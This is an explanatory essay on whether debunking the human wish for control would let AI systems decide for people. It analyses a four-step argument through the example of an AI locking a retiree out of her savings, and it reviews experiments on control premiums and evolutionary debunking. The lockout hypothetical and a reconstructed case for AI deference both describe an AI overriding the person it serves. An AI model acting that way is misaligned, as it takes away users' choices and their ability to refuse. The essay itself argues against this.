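# Does debunking the desire for control justify AI deciding for people?

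## What is the argument, and what does it assume?

The desire for control is the wish to make or keep the decisions that shape one's own life, whether or not someone else would decide better. Most adults want to make large decisions themselves, such as where to live, which medical treatment to accept, and what to do with their money. Many still want this when they know someone else would choose better. Psychologists study this wish as a need for control. Moral philosophers discuss it mostly in debates about paternalism, which means interfering with a person's choice, or deciding in their place, for their own good and without their consent.

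Artificial intelligence (AI) makes the matter more pressing because it is harder to object that an outsider knows too little about your life to choose well for you. People could usually say this to a meddling official or relative, but it is less convincing against a system with access to years of their medical records and bank statements. *Positive Alignment* (2026), a paper on designing AI to support human flourishing, lists as an open problem the question of when a system may constrain, redirect or resist a user's stated preferences for the sake of the user's longer-term flourishing. It also leaves open whether individuals, communities, AI companies, democratic institutions or others have the standing to define flourishing.

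One argument is that people want control only because having it has usually led to better results. On this view, when an AI system gets even better results, nothing is lost by setting that desire aside, and the system may decide for people even against their wishes. This is a debunking argument, an argument that a belief or desire loses its standing once we learn what caused it.

### Mara's savings

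Mara is 58 and insists on managing her own retirement savings. The company that holds her account runs an AI system that would probably do better. Mara knows this, but she has turned down the company's offer to let the system take over. The system could lock her out of the account and manage the money anyway, but would that be permissible?

Mara is also of sound mind, she understands the risk, and nobody else depends on the money. If she were confused, or if a child stood to lose a home, many people would accept an intervention for reasons unrelated to where her desire for control came from.

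### The four steps

Written out, the argument runs as follows.

1. People desire control over their own lives because control has tended to bring better outcomes.
2. So control has no value apart from those outcomes.
3. An AI system can secure better outcomes for a person than the person can.
4. So the AI system may override the person.

Overriding someone means deciding a matter against their expressed wish and leaving them no effective way to refuse. Applied to Mara, the reasoning is that people who controlled their own affairs generally did better than people who did not, and that this is why Mara wants control. On this reasoning, her control of the account is worth only the pension it produces. The system can produce a better pension, so it may lock her out.

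The steps are different kinds of claims. Biologists and psychologists can investigate step 1. No experiment alone could establish step 2, because it concerns what is worth having. Step 3 is a forecast about a technology, and it has no definite meaning without an outcome standard, a measure of which results are better for a person. One pension can be better than another because it is larger, because it is steadier, or because the money is in companies Mara approves of. Step 4 is a claim about what is permitted. Each of the two uses of "so" marks an inference from one kind of claim to another.

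Step 1 has respectable support. In *Born to Choose*, Leotti, Iyengar and Ochsner (2010) reviewed research on animals, psychiatric patients and brain imaging, and concluded that natural selection gave human beings a need for control because it helped them survive. They reason that a creature would have little incentive to face even a slight challenge if it did not believe it could bring about what it wanted. But much of their evidence concerns the perception of control, which they report can calm people who control nothing. Part of what helped our ancestors may therefore have been the feeling of control rather than its results. This complicates step 1 but does not refute it, and the larger difficulty is how the argument goes on to use step 1.

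### Three readings of one sentence

"Control only serves better outcomes" sounds like a single claim. It can mean at least three things:

- The origin claim: the desire for control evolved because control brought better outcomes.
- The motive claim: a person who wants control wants it only as a means to better outcomes.
- The value claim: control has only instrumental value.

Instrumental value is the value a thing has because of its effects on other things (EA Forum, *Intrinsic vs. instrumental value*). Final value, by contrast, is the value a thing has as an end, for its own sake. *A Distinction in Value* (Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen, 1999) separates final value from intrinsic value in the strict sense, which depends only on a thing's internal properties. Mara's control over her savings might be worth having for its own sake because of how it relates to the rest of her life. It would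 then have final value without having strict intrinsic value.

A biologist could establish the origin claim without meeting Mara. The motive claim is about Mara's psychology, so testing it would require questioning her or watching what she is willing to give up. The value claim could be false even if the other two were true.

The step from a trait's origin to its owner's motive is the easiest to take without noticing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI and rationality, warns against it in Read the Sequences' *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Human taste buds favour sugar and fat because those foods were scarce and kept our ancestors alive. People eat ice cream today because they like it, not to avoid starvation or spread their genes. The cause of a trait, its present effects and what it means to its owner are separate facts, and Yudkowsky leaves the last to the owner's moral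 philosophy. Biologists similarly distinguish "ultimate" explanations, which give the reason a behaviour exists, from "proximate" ones, which describe how it works. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West wrote *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences* because they saw researchers on human behaviour confusing the two.

Philosophers use "ultimate" in a different sense. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, an instrumental desire is one that a person has because she thinks satisfying it will lead to something else she wants. For example, someone who wants an espresso and believes the best one is on Main Street comes to want to go to Main Street. An ultimate desire is a desire for something for its own sake, and does not come from such reasoning. The entry reports a point from Elliott Sober and David Sloan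 Wilson that also applies to control. Natural selection might well have given parents an ultimate desire for their children's welfare, because parents with that desire left more descendants. The desire's evolutionary history would then be self-serving, but the parents would still want their children to do well for the children's sake.

Gualtiero Piccinini and Armin Schulz, whose view the same entry describes, think the history does matter. They hold that a desire to help others is tainted by egoism if the person acquired it through rewards. But they allow that the desire can still be an ultimate one, and they count it as a form of altruism. By the same reasoning, a woman who has learned to enjoy running her own affairs through a lifetime of small successes may now want to run them for no further reason.

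*Born to Choose* contains the clearest illustration, since it starts from something close to step 1 and arrives at the opposite of the motive claim. Leotti and colleagues write that choice lets organisms pick the behaviour that leads to good outcomes, so one would expect opportunities to choose to be desirable "in and of themselves". On their account, people came to find control rewarding in itself because it was useful.

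Another argument for the motive claim starts from logic. *Values and control*, a short forum post, observes that anyone who values anything has a reason to value the power to bring it about. This is hard to deny, and it makes control a means to nearly everything, but it doesn't show that control is only a means. People want health so that they can work and travel, for example, but most would want it even without those benefits.

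Someone's motive for wanting a thing also doesn't establish what the thing is worth. A man may join a choir only to meet clients, even if singing is worth doing for its own sake. Another person may prize something for itself when it is worth very little. So if a psychologist proved that Mara wants control only for the sake of her pension, that would not settle whether her control matters for some other reason.

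The argument relies heavily on switching readings between steps 1 and 2, which becomes clear when one reading is kept throughout. On the origin claim, step 1 is plausible, but step 2 does not follow. On the motive claim, step 1 needs evidence about what people want now, and some of that evidence points the other way. *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017) found that people knowingly gave up some expected gain, called a control premium, to keep a decision in their own hands. On the value claim, step 1 already contains step 2, so the argument assumes its conclusion.

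### Advising, setting a default, taking over, overriding

"Letting AI decide" is just as loose a phrase. The system that watches over Mara's account could do four quite different things.

The system could advise Mara, telling her that one of her funds charges too much and recommending another, but leave the choice to her. It could set a default, moving her savings into the mix it selects unless she objects. Employers already do something similar when they enrol staff in a retirement plan automatically and let them opt out. Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reports that this practice has raised savings rates. The system could also decide by delegation if Mara chose to hand over the account, usually with the power to take it back. Or it could override her by locking her out of the account even though she objects.

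Dworkin's analysis of paternalism shows where these differ morally. On his account, an act is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, is done without their consent, and is done only because the actor believes it will promote their welfare, interests, values or good. Honest advice does not interfere with Mara's liberty or autonomy, though lying to her about her funds or withholding information she has a right to would. She consents to delegation, but the lockout meets all three conditions.

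Defaults sit in between. Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar who helped found the modern study of "nudges", defends them in *Liberal AI* (2026). He argues that AI-powered "Choice Engines" could help people overcome missing information and predictable errors while respecting their freedom to choose otherwise. He and Richard Thaler define a nudge as something that changes behaviour predictably without forbidding any option or much changing the financial incentives. Brendan McCord doubts that the freedom survives in practice. In the Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* (2026), he argues that people who let a Choice Engine weigh every important decision for years will lose the judgement that makes opting out worthwhile. If he is right, a default can gradually become an override without any rule changing, which is why the definition of override depends on whether people have an *effective* way to refuse.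 Mara's case is nowhere near that border, because she has already refused.

The argument's conclusion, step 4, supports overriding people's choices, not just advising them. Most reasons people give for AI guidance (it is better informed, does not tire, and spots patterns that amateurs miss) support advice at least as well, and someone could accept the first three steps and recommend nothing stronger than a warning. *Paternalism after behavioral economics* (Sunstein, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes coercive paternalists, who favour mandates and bans, from libertarian paternalists, who favour warnings and automatic enrolment, and from antipaternalists. Because step 4 overrides people's choices, it belongs with mandates and bans.

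Two of Dworkin's further distinctions show how strong this conclusion is. A soft paternalist would stop a man from stepping onto a damaged bridge only to find out whether he knows about the damage, and would have to let him cross if he knows and still wants to. Mara's choice is already informed, so locking her out requires hard paternalism, the view that others may sometimes interfere even with an informed and voluntary choice.

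The other distinction, between weak and strong paternalism, explains the motive claim's role in the argument. Weak paternalism permits interference with a person's means when those means will defeat her own ends, as when the law makes people who prefer safety to convenience wear seatbelts. Strong paternalism permits interference with the ends themselves, on the ground that they are mistaken or irrational. If Mara wants control only as a means to a good pension, the lockout corrects a poor choice of means and counts as weak paternalism. If she wants control for its own sake, the same lockout defeats one of her ends. A defender of the argument can therefore use the motive claim to present a strong intervention as a weak one.

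### The closest published statement

The closest published version of the argument comes from people who reject it. It appears in *Live by the Claude, Die by the Claude* (August 2025), from the Cosmos Institute, which runs fellowships and grants for people who build AI with human flourishing in mind. The title comes from an internet joke about students who ask Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what to do at every turn. The paper treats the joke as having serious philosophical reasons behind it, and reconstructs the case for what it calls AI deference, which means accepting an AI system's judgement in place of one's own, as opposed to using the system as a tool.

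The argument starts from the "outside view", which means deciding by base rates and the record of similar cases instead of by personal impressions. Insurers and engineers use it successfully. A proponent then extends it to moral judgement and adds four arguments from human weakness. The first is that people neglect scale, and so undervalue distant and future lives. The second is that they are morally confused, because their intuitions evolved for small tribal groups. The third is that they fail to coordinate on problems such as climate change. The fourth is that they fail to satisfy even their own preferences, since they eat and drink too much and try things that do not work. The proponent concludes that if people report more satisfaction when algorithms help them choose, "the preference for autonomy over optimization is itself a bias", an attachment to process at the expense of well-being.

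This partly overlaps with the four numbered steps, but only the last of the four arguments is about the good of the person whose choice is at stake. A system that locked Mara out for the sake of future generations would not be acting paternalistically, whether or not it was right to do so. The conclusions also differ, because a duty to defer falls on Mara, who could fulfil it by delegating, while a permission to override belongs to the system. The coordination argument does go as far as limiting people's choices, with a comparison to Hobbes's all-powerful sovereign, but mainly to solve collective problems.

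The charge of bias also needs more support than the proponent gives it. The proponent says people's actual choices favour better outcomes over the freedom to choose, but this fits poorly with the evidence that people will pay to keep a decision. A deeper problem is that anyone who wants to satisfy people's preferences has to count their preference for autonomy, unless something disqualifies it. The debunking story offers a reason to disqualify it, which is that the preference is left over from a time when nobody else could make their decisions better. The origin of the desire therefore matters a great deal to the argument, and a proponent would do well to add step 1 to the published version.

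The Cosmos Institute authors also argue that the whole case mistakenly treats a good life as a set of outcomes, when living well consists partly in choosing, struggling and learning from mistakes. They add that a system able to shape people's preferences could produce the satisfaction that its defenders cite as evidence of its success.

### The gaps between the steps

- Within step 1: whether people want control only for its results, whatever the origin of the desire.
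- From step 1 to step 2: whether the cause of a desire can discredit it, or reveal what its object is worth.
- From step 2 to step 3: whose outcome standard makes the system's result the better one, Mara's or the system's.
- From step 3 to step 4: whether doing better for a person gives anyone permission to decide against her wish.
- From a desire's history to its dismissal: whether it still counts if Mara would keep it when fully informed, or endorses it once she knows its origin.
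- From the argument to its use: who may judge that a particular person's desire has lost its standing.

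## Do people want control only for its results?

Mara turned down a system that would probably earn her more, but she may still want control only for its results. She may doubt the company's forecasts, expect to learn something useful by managing the money, or suspect that the fees will rise once she has handed over the account. To test whether people also want control for its own sake, researchers set up situations in which keeping a decision brings no advantage, or even a known loss, and watch what people do. If the motive claim is right and people want control only as a means, they should be indifferent when the results are equal and give up control whenever someone else would do better.

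### Animals that prefer to choose

Leotti and colleagues, however, argue that choice evolved to be rewarding in itself because it helped animals survive. If they are right, an animal should like having a choice even when it gains nothing by choosing.

Englund and Cronin (2023) report in *Choice, control, and animal welfare* that pigeons, rats and monkeys prefer two options to one even when the reward is the same. In the most careful test they describe, monkeys chose between two icons on a screen. One icon let a monkey decide the order in which it would do a set of computer tasks, and the other made it follow an order set by the computer. The monkeys preferred to decide. They still preferred it when the computer's order copied the one they had picked before, so deciding got them nothing extra.

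This fits the evolutionary account but doesn't confirm that the preference evolved, because a monkey might learn within its own lifetime that having options usually brings rewards, and carry the habit into the laboratory. Researchers also can't ask a monkey what it wants, but they can ask people, and can charge them for having a choice.

### Do people overrate what control will get them?

A defender of the motive claim can say that people who cling to useless control wrongly believe it is useful. If so, they still want control for its results.

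For decades psychologists thought they had found this mistake. In *The Illusion of Control*, Langer (1975) defined the illusion as expecting a higher chance of personal success than the objective odds warrant. She predicted that features of games of skill, such as choice, competition and involvement, would make people overconfident in games of pure chance. In her best-known experiment, some people picked their own lottery ticket and others were given one. All the tickets had the same chance of winning. When the experimenter offered to buy the tickets back, the average price was $8.67 for people who had picked theirs and $1.96 for people who had not, according to Monson, James and colleagues (2024) in *Illusion of Control or Passive Superstition*. In another of her experiments, described by Clark and Wohl (2021), some people were involved with their ticket over several days and others for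 only one. Langer then offered everyone a ticket in a different lottery with obviously better odds. Of the people involved over several days, 64% kept their original ticket, compared with 32% of the others.

But people may refuse to sell a ticket without believing that it is more likely to win. Klusowski, Small and Simmons (2021) point out that Langer's tickets carried football players, letters or symbols, so people may have picked one they liked. They may also have dreaded the regret of giving up a ticket they had chosen and then seeing it win. Klusowski and colleagues expected the illusion to hold up in their own 17 experiments, which had 10,825 participants in all, but it did not. In one experiment, people either chose a number from 1 to 6 or received one at random, and then bet part of a 50-cent bonus on it. Both groups bet 21 cents on average. In the few cases where choosers did rate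 their chances higher, the cause was a belief they already held. For example, someone who already thinks the middle ticket is lucky will choose it if she can, and so will rate her chances higher.

Monson and colleagues repeated the last of these experiments with 3,064 people. The experimenters hid a dollar at random in one of three boxes, told participants that each box had an equal chance, and asked them for the odds. About 22% gave unequal odds, whether they had chosen a box themselves or a computer had picked one for them.

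So choosing does not seem to make people overrate their luck, and defenders of the motive claim cannot rely on that explanation. Their opponents' evidence may also be weak, because Langer's ticket holders may have asked high prices out of attachment to a favourite footballer or fear of regret rather than a desire for control.

### Putting a price on control

Economists have since built a much better test. A person who refuses to hand over a decision may simply expect the other party to do badly, or may dislike risk. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) accounts for this by finding the exact point at which a person no longer minds who decides, then putting a price on what she would get by keeping the decision and what she would get by handing it over.

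The experiment uses a game in which two players, a principal and an agent, share a project that can succeed or fail. Whoever holds the right to decide picks one of two versions of the project. In most games, one version pays the principal a little more and the other pays the agent a little more. The decider also picks a level of effort, which is the percentage chance of success, and pays for it. The principal holds the right at first, and she names the lowest effort from the agent at which she would give it up. If the agent has secretly chosen at least that much, the right passes to the agent. Otherwise, she keeps it.

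She cannot see or influence the agent's choice, so her best course is to name the level of effort at which keeping the decision and handing it over are equally good for her. Her guesses about what the agent will do therefore don't affect the measurement.

One of the games shows how this works. Success pays the principal 220 points under her own version and 190 under the agent's, and failure pays her 100. An effort of E costs 0.01 × E² points. A principal who cares only about her average winnings would choose an effort of 60, at a cost of 36 points, and could expect:

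0.6 × 220 + 0.4 × 100 − 36 = 136 points

If the agent decides, she pays nothing for effort, and an effort of 40 from the agent already gives her the same:

0.4 × 190 + 0.6 × 100 = 136 points

She should therefore hand over the decision once the agent's effort reaches 40. Suppose she demands 60 instead. The agent's effort would then bring her 154 points on average, but she treats that as no better than 136 points under her own control. She would therefore give up 18 points to make the decision herself.

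Real people may dislike risk or care what the agent earns, so Bartling and colleagues did not rely on averages like these. Later in the session they turned each principal's choices back into plain gambles, with no mention of agents or decisions. Each game produced a "control lottery", which is what she would face if she kept the right, and a "delegation lottery", which is what she would face if the agent did exactly the minimum she had demanded. She saw all 20 gambles in random order, without knowing where they came from. For each she stated its certainty equivalent, the smallest sure payment she would accept in its place. At her point of indifference, this equation must hold:

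certainty equivalent of control lottery + intrinsic value of the decision right = certainty equivalent of delegation lottery

The control premium is the second certainty equivalent minus the first. If she wanted control only for what it earned her, the premium would be zero, because her own choices had made the two gambles equally attractive.

The 69 principals valued the delegation lotteries more highly than the control lotteries, by an average premium of 16.7%. The premium was positive for 83% of them and negative for 16%. The average premium was also positive in each of the ten versions of the game they played, which had different payoffs and costs. It falls to 7.1% when one compares average winnings instead of the sums people stated.

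Bartling and colleagues also checked several rival explanations. People who hated losses more did not place a larger premium on making the decision themselves. An illusion of control does not explain the premium either, because 91% of the principals would pay nothing to roll the dice that settled their winnings.

### Higher stakes and a friendlier agent

Five of the ten games were copies of the other five with every payoff doubled, and the premium roughly doubled as well. For Mara, a small fixed fee for the pleasure of deciding would be trivial next to a pension, but a premium that grows with the stakes would not be. It is unclear whether the premium keeps growing at that scale, since the participants were mostly students in Zurich who earned about 75 francs each.

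The games also differed in how closely the agent's interests matched the principal's. The premium was significantly larger when interests were close or identical than when they were far apart, with no significant difference between close and identical. People do have more reason to keep control when the agent's interests differ from theirs, but that reason is about results, so the method subtracts it when calculating the premium.

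A well-aligned AI system would remove many of Mara's instrumental reasons to keep the account, and she might well become more willing to delegate overall. But the experiment gives no reason to expect the rest of her reluctance to fade too, since that kind of reluctance was largest when the agent was most trustworthy. This bears on the common hope that people will stop resisting AI once a system reliably pursues their goals.

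"Alignment" here means only that two students would earn similar amounts from the same project. Bartling and colleagues suggest that people feel more comfortable deciding when the decision also benefits the other person than when it leaves that person worse off. An AI system has no earnings that Mara's decision could raise or lower, so if this explanation is correct, the pattern may not carry over to her case.

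### What is it about deciding?

A premium shows that people want something besides the money, but it doesn't show what that is. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, considered three possible motives. A person might dislike being subject to someone else's decision (independence), enjoy deciding for someone else (power), or want to carry out her own decision regardless of anyone else (self-reliance). They ran the same game in France and Japan and sometimes replaced the agent with a simple computer program.

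| Who decides if the principal lets go | Who else's money is at stake | Motives that could make her hold on |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | That person's | Independence, power, self-reliance |
| A program | Nobody's | Self-reliance |
| A program | A passive person's | Power, self-reliance |

Subtracting one premium from another then separates the motives. The premium for keeping control when the alternative is the program, with no other person involved, measures self-reliance. The increase when a passive person's money is also at stake measures power. Any further increase when the alternative decider is a human instead of the program measures independence.

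Ferreira and colleagues found a premium of 13% to 25% across the two countries and three set-ups. People held on to the decision even when they faced only the program and had nobody to dominate or be dominated by. In that set-up, the premium was worth 36.5 points in France and 40.9 in Japan. Neither independence nor power made a significant positive contribution to the premium in either country.

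This is the most suggestive result in the literature for AI, since it implies that people still want control when the alternative is a machine deciding. But the program picked its effort at random, so it was nothing like a capable adviser. "Self-reliance" is also a generous label, because it covers whatever remains after the other two motives are taken out.

Other experiments also suggest that it matters who or what would decide. Freundt, Herz and Kopp (2023), in *Intrinsic Preferences for Choice Autonomy*, used a shorter method with 1,422 people online. They found two gambles that a participant liked equally, then asked what she would pay to pick between them herself instead of letting another person pick. Picking couldn't get her a gamble she liked more, so it had no value as a means. The average premium was 5.2% of the expected utility of the decision. The premium fell by half when a coin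 toss replaced the other person.

The disagreement may come partly from the designs, since Ferreira's principals planned a project and put effort into it, while Freundt's participants only picked. In Estache (2025), people solved tasks and then chose whose answer would determine their pay. They preferred their own answer to a partner's, as usual, but the preference disappeared when the alternative was a random draw between the two answers. Having some say seems to have been enough for them, even without the final decision. If so, a system that gave real weight to Mara's judgement might satisfy some of her desire for control without leaving her in sole charge.

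### Paying with open eyes

The people who paid a control premium in the experiment by Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot knew what control was costing them. They had all the information they needed to earn the most and lose the least, and overconfidence did not explain their choices. If people did not realise what they were losing, none of this evidence would count for much.

In *Intrinsic motivation for choice varies with individual risk attitudes* (2023), Munuera, Ribes Agost and colleagues measured how much reward people would give up to choose for themselves. In each round, participants took either a "free" option, which let them choose between two pictures, or a "forced" option, which gave them one picture selected by the computer. Each picture paid out with a fixed probability, which participants had learned in training. When the best picture under each option paid out equally often,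 the 58 participants took the free option 64% of the time. They favored it even when one free picture always paid out and the other never did. Choosing could not improve their results in that condition, and occasional mistakes made them worse. Participants also had nothing left to discover, so curiosity is a poor explanation.

With another 36 participants, Munuera and colleagues kept the best free picture at a 75% chance of reward and raised the forced one from 75% to 85% and then 95%. The share of free choices fell from 68% to 49% and then to 39%. The researchers estimated that people would be indifferent when the forced picture gave a reward 88% of the time, about 17% more often than the free one. Participants guessed the odds fairly accurately when asked, so most of those who still chose the free option at 95% probably knew it was costing them money.

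To fit this behaviour, the researchers had to assume in their model that people overvalue rewards they obtain by choosing. People may be paying for control as a separate good. Or a euro they win by their own choice may be worth more to them than a euro someone gives them. Bartling and colleagues also raise this second possibility, citing the philosopher Robert Nozick's idea that people give their lives meaning by shaping them according to their own plan.

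On the second interpretation, control does serve a result, so the motive claim is true in a sense, but this doesn't support overriding people. If Mara wants a pension that she built herself, no system can produce that result by locking her out.

### People who would rather not choose

People vary a good deal around the average premium. In the online experiment by Freundt and colleagues, 53.8% of participants paid to choose, 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and 27.1% paid to have someone else choose. Dykstra, Exley and Niederle (2022) found in *When Do Individuals Give Up Agency* that people give up a decision more readily when they are less sure what they would pick. Their additional results suggest that these people are glad to avoid deciding.

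Fear of losing money has a similar effect. In *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues, 2022), 77 students drew cards for money under two automated managers. One manager let them choose their cards, and the other told them which deck to use. On an easy task, 85% preferred the manager that let them choose. On a task too hard for most of them, where they lost money by choosing and gained it by obeying, 56% preferred the manager that gave orders.

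That 56% is about 43 students out of 77, which is hard to distinguish from an even split, and almost half still preferred to choose when they could expect to lose by it. An earlier experiment by the same group, which DeCaro and colleagues summarise, shows more clearly how the preference for choice depended on the money at stake. When the offers differed by only a dollar, such as $8 with choice against $9 without, 64% wanted the choice, but 93% gave it up when the offers were $1 with choice and $9 without.

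This doesn't really support the motive claim. People who give up one thing to get another usually want both, and a person who wanted control only for its results would not have taken $8 over $9. The experiments do count against any suggestion that everyone wants control, or wants it at any price. They also show that people are most likely to give up control when they feel the task is beyond them and their money is at risk. An AI system will often have the most to offer at those moments, and people may agree to arrangements that they would refuse when calmer.

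DeCaro and colleagues also describe a study very close to Mara's situation. In 2006 a researcher named Tyler offered retirees a choice between a retirement plan with an average return and a caring adviser who consulted them, and one with an above-average return and no special consultation. The plan with the adviser was the choice of 62%, despite its lower return. Consultation is less than control, but these were people thinking about retirement money rather than students playing for points.

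### When people gain or lose control

Experiments with points and pictures last an hour or two. Losing control of one's life lasts much longer, and the evidence about it is different in kind.

Some of the evidence comes from stress research. Dogs that had received inescapable electric shocks later made no attempt to escape shocks they could have avoided, an effect known as learned helplessness. In a study that Englund and Cronin describe, monkeys that could press a lever to avoid an unpleasant noise had about the same levels of the stress hormone cortisol as monkeys that never heard it, while monkeys without that control had raised levels. The lever may have helped partly by sparing the monkeys some noise. An experiment on people avoided this problem by giving both groups shocks at the same rate. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* (Ly, Wang and colleagues, 2019) reports that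 the people who could escape the shocks later unlearned their fear faster than those who could not.

The best-known studies of ordinary life took place in homes for the elderly. In 1976 Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin reported on 91 residents of an American nursing home. On one floor, the administrator told residents that they were responsible for running their own lives, and let them choose a plant to look after. On another floor, he stressed what the staff would do for residents, and nurses watered the plants. The first group became more active and reported feeling happier. Eighteen months later, 7 of the 47 residents in that group had died, compared with 13 of the 44 in the other.

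Those deaths made the study famous, but they are weak evidence. A standard test gives a p-value of about 0.09, which means chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eleven. Langer and Rodin also assigned treatments by floor rather than by resident, so any other difference between the two floors could have produced the result.

Richard Schulz arranged for students to visit residents of a retirement home. He divided 40 residents into four small groups. One group decided when visits would happen and how long they would last, one knew the times in advance, one received visits at random, and one received none. The residents who controlled their visits did better than those with random visits or none, but so did the residents who merely knew when to expect them. Predictability may therefore have done much of the work. Schulz and Barbara Hanusa followed the residents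 up in 1978, after the visits had stopped. Those who had benefited had declined, while the others had stayed much the same. With about ten people in each group, one or two illnesses could shift an average, and this is thin support for any general law. It does at least raise the possibility that giving people control and then taking it away leaves them worse off than never giving it. (How much such harm should count in a calculation of someone's welfare is a later question.)

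Ly and colleagues report that believing one has control often affects behaviour more than actually having it, which complicates all of these findings. A company could therefore give Mara a screen full of sliders that change nothing, and she might be just as calm and motivated as if they worked. The sliders would satisfy her if she wants only to feel in control, but they would be a fraud if she wants actual control. We cannot tell from the premium experiments which of these people want, because the participants who paid for control really got it and knew that they had it.

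### Handing decisions to AI

The most recent experiments replace the human agent or the simple program with an AI system. *Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting, in which each participant was asked about delegating to an AI and to a human. Participants delegated too few decisions to either, even after learning that both performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human. These results suggest that much of what researchers have long described as aversion to algorithms is a general wish to decide for oneself, which would fit the earlier experiments.

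The other recent work, *Invisible Paternalism in Agentic IS* (Mihale-Wilson, 2025), is a field study of how people respond when AI assistants act with more or less initiative in everyday situations. Across 23 scenarios, the 305 participants broadly accepted what Mihale-Wilson calls soft paternalism, but consistently resisted assistants that acted entirely on their own. ("Soft" here contrasts with full autonomy for the assistant, whereas for Dworkin it means checking whether someone's choice is informed.) Oddly, given this resistance, participants did not always think the fully autonomous actions reduced their own autonomy. They may have failed to notice what they were losing, or they may have resisted for a more ordinary reason, such as fear of mistakes.

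Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues (2026), in *What to Delegate, What to Preserve*, surveyed 289 American adults who had used AI before. Each considered nine tasks from a set of 45 and said how much of each they would want an AI to do if it could do the whole thing. They chose the entire task 15% of the time, none of it 16% of the time, and something in between for the rest. People were most keen to hand over travel and communication, and least keen to hand over mental health and emotional support. For personal finance, 17% of answers were "the entire amount" and about 19% were "none", so Mara's preference and its opposite are both fairly common.

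Wheeler and colleagues conclude that people often want "bounded autonomy", in which the AI does much of the work and a human keeps oversight or the final say. One participant wanted a system to act "autonomously, but I want to approve and review major changes". Their own coding makes this look like a less common demand than the phrase suggests, since only 8.8% of the written answers explicitly kept a right to review, approve or decide. (Far more asked for help or collaboration, which can be a quieter way of staying in charge.)

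The survey also shows that much of people's reluctance does concern results. Each extra point of trust in the AI, on a five-point scale, went with wanting almost half a point more automation. People who worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling wanted less automation, but this link was about a sixth as strong. The questions were hypothetical, and answering them cost people no money. The answers are a useful guide to where people would welcome AI, but the paid experiments are much better evidence of why people want control.

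### Is control worth what people pay for it?

On that evidence, the claim that people want control only for its results is false of people in general. Most participants gave up money to keep a decision even when they could expect no better result from it. This held in several countries and across quite different study designs. The claim may still be true of particular people, including the quarter or so who would pay to be rid of a choice, and we can't tell from an average whether Mara is one of them.

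*Choose Your Agent* (2026), a study of AI assistance in negotiation, distinguishes when users *should* hand decisions to an AI from when they actually do. A control premium, which is what people give up to keep control, bears directly only on when they do. It doesn't by itself show that control is valuable, just as people's willingness to pay for cigarettes and horoscopes doesn't show that either is good for them.

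Someone who wants to debunk the desire for control can therefore accept every result here and say the 16.7% is what people lose by mistakenly keeping an old habit now that others can decide better, while someone who values control for its own sake can call it the price of a real good that the experimenters' points leave out. Further measurement of the premium wouldn't settle who is right. The debunker needs a reason to think the desire itself is defective, and the reason offered is where the desire came from.

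## Can the origin of a desire discredit it?

Pointing to the cause of a belief is often a bad way to attack it. In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011), Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, discusses a suggestion that Karl Marx's views on alienation came from a painful skin disease said to cause self-loathing. Even if this were true, it would not count against the views. To reject them, a critic would have to find fault with Marx's reasons. Someone who says that Mara wants to manage her own savings only because of how her ancestors lived may be making the same mistake.

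But the cause of a belief can discredit it. If a woman decides what to believe by flipping a coin, nothing connects her belief with the truth, and she should give it up once she realises this. Kahane calls such a cause off-track. Most off-track causes are less random than a coin. A doting mother, for example, may believe that whatever her son does is admirable, and would believe it just as firmly if he did the opposite.

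### The argument line by line

Kahane sets out the general form of a debunking argument in three lines:

- Causal premise: some cause explains a person's belief.
- Epistemic premise: that cause is an off-track process.
- Conclusion: the person's belief is unjustified.

The belief at issue here is that control is good for its own sake. Applied to Mara, the lines become:

- Natural selection explains why Mara believes that control over her own life is good for its own sake.
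- Natural selection is an off-track process where such beliefs are concerned.
- So Mara's belief is unjustified.

The causal premise requires more than an irrelevant cause, since every belief has some. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but this doesn't count against the theory of relativity. Kahane therefore requires that the off-track cause leave no room for anything that would have led the person towards the truth. He also allows that good reasons can come to sustain a belief that had an off-track cause. Mara, for example, may have wanted her own way as a child, like most children, and then concluded after years under a domineering manager that taking orders was bad for her, even when the orders were sensible. In that case, her experience may now sustain the belief.

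A debunker can reply that this experience taught Mara something only because being ordered about already struck her as bad in itself. Kahane agrees that at some point we have no further reasons to give, and that beliefs about what is good for its own sake seem to rest only on reflecting on the thing itself. This makes them unusually easy to debunk. If natural selection explains why Mara has the intuition, she may have no other support for it.

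It is uncertain how much evolution explains the desire for control. People differ widely in how much control they want, and some will pay to have someone else choose. Kahane thinks the diversity of people's values makes it very unlikely that evolution straightforwardly explains all of them. He suggests that where evolution only partly influenced a belief, the belief should lose justification in proportion to that influence. It would not help Mara to show that the desire for control arose by genetic drift, without ever being useful, because that would make its origin even more like a coin toss.

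The epistemic premise is easier to accept, because natural selection favours whatever leaves more descendants, and having true beliefs about final value has no obvious effect on that. But a process that is off-track about final value can still be reliable about other questions. According to step 1 of the argument for overriding Mara, people came to want control because it brought better outcomes. If so, selection did respond to whether control was useful. The evolutionary story therefore gives some support to the belief that control is a good means, at least in conditions like those our ancestors faced, but none to the belief that control has final value.

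### From beliefs to desires

Mara may want to run her own account without having any beliefs about final value. In *In Defense of Happiness*, Silverstein (2000) shows how easily people confuse desires with beliefs about value when they discuss a thought experiment of Robert Nozick's. Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they liked. He thought most people would refuse to spend their lives on it, and concluded that more than our experiences matters to us. Silverstein replies that "matters" can mean either that we care about a thing or that it is good for us, and that the first doesn't establish the second. Similarly, undermining any belief Mara has that control is good for her would not by itself undermine her desire for it.

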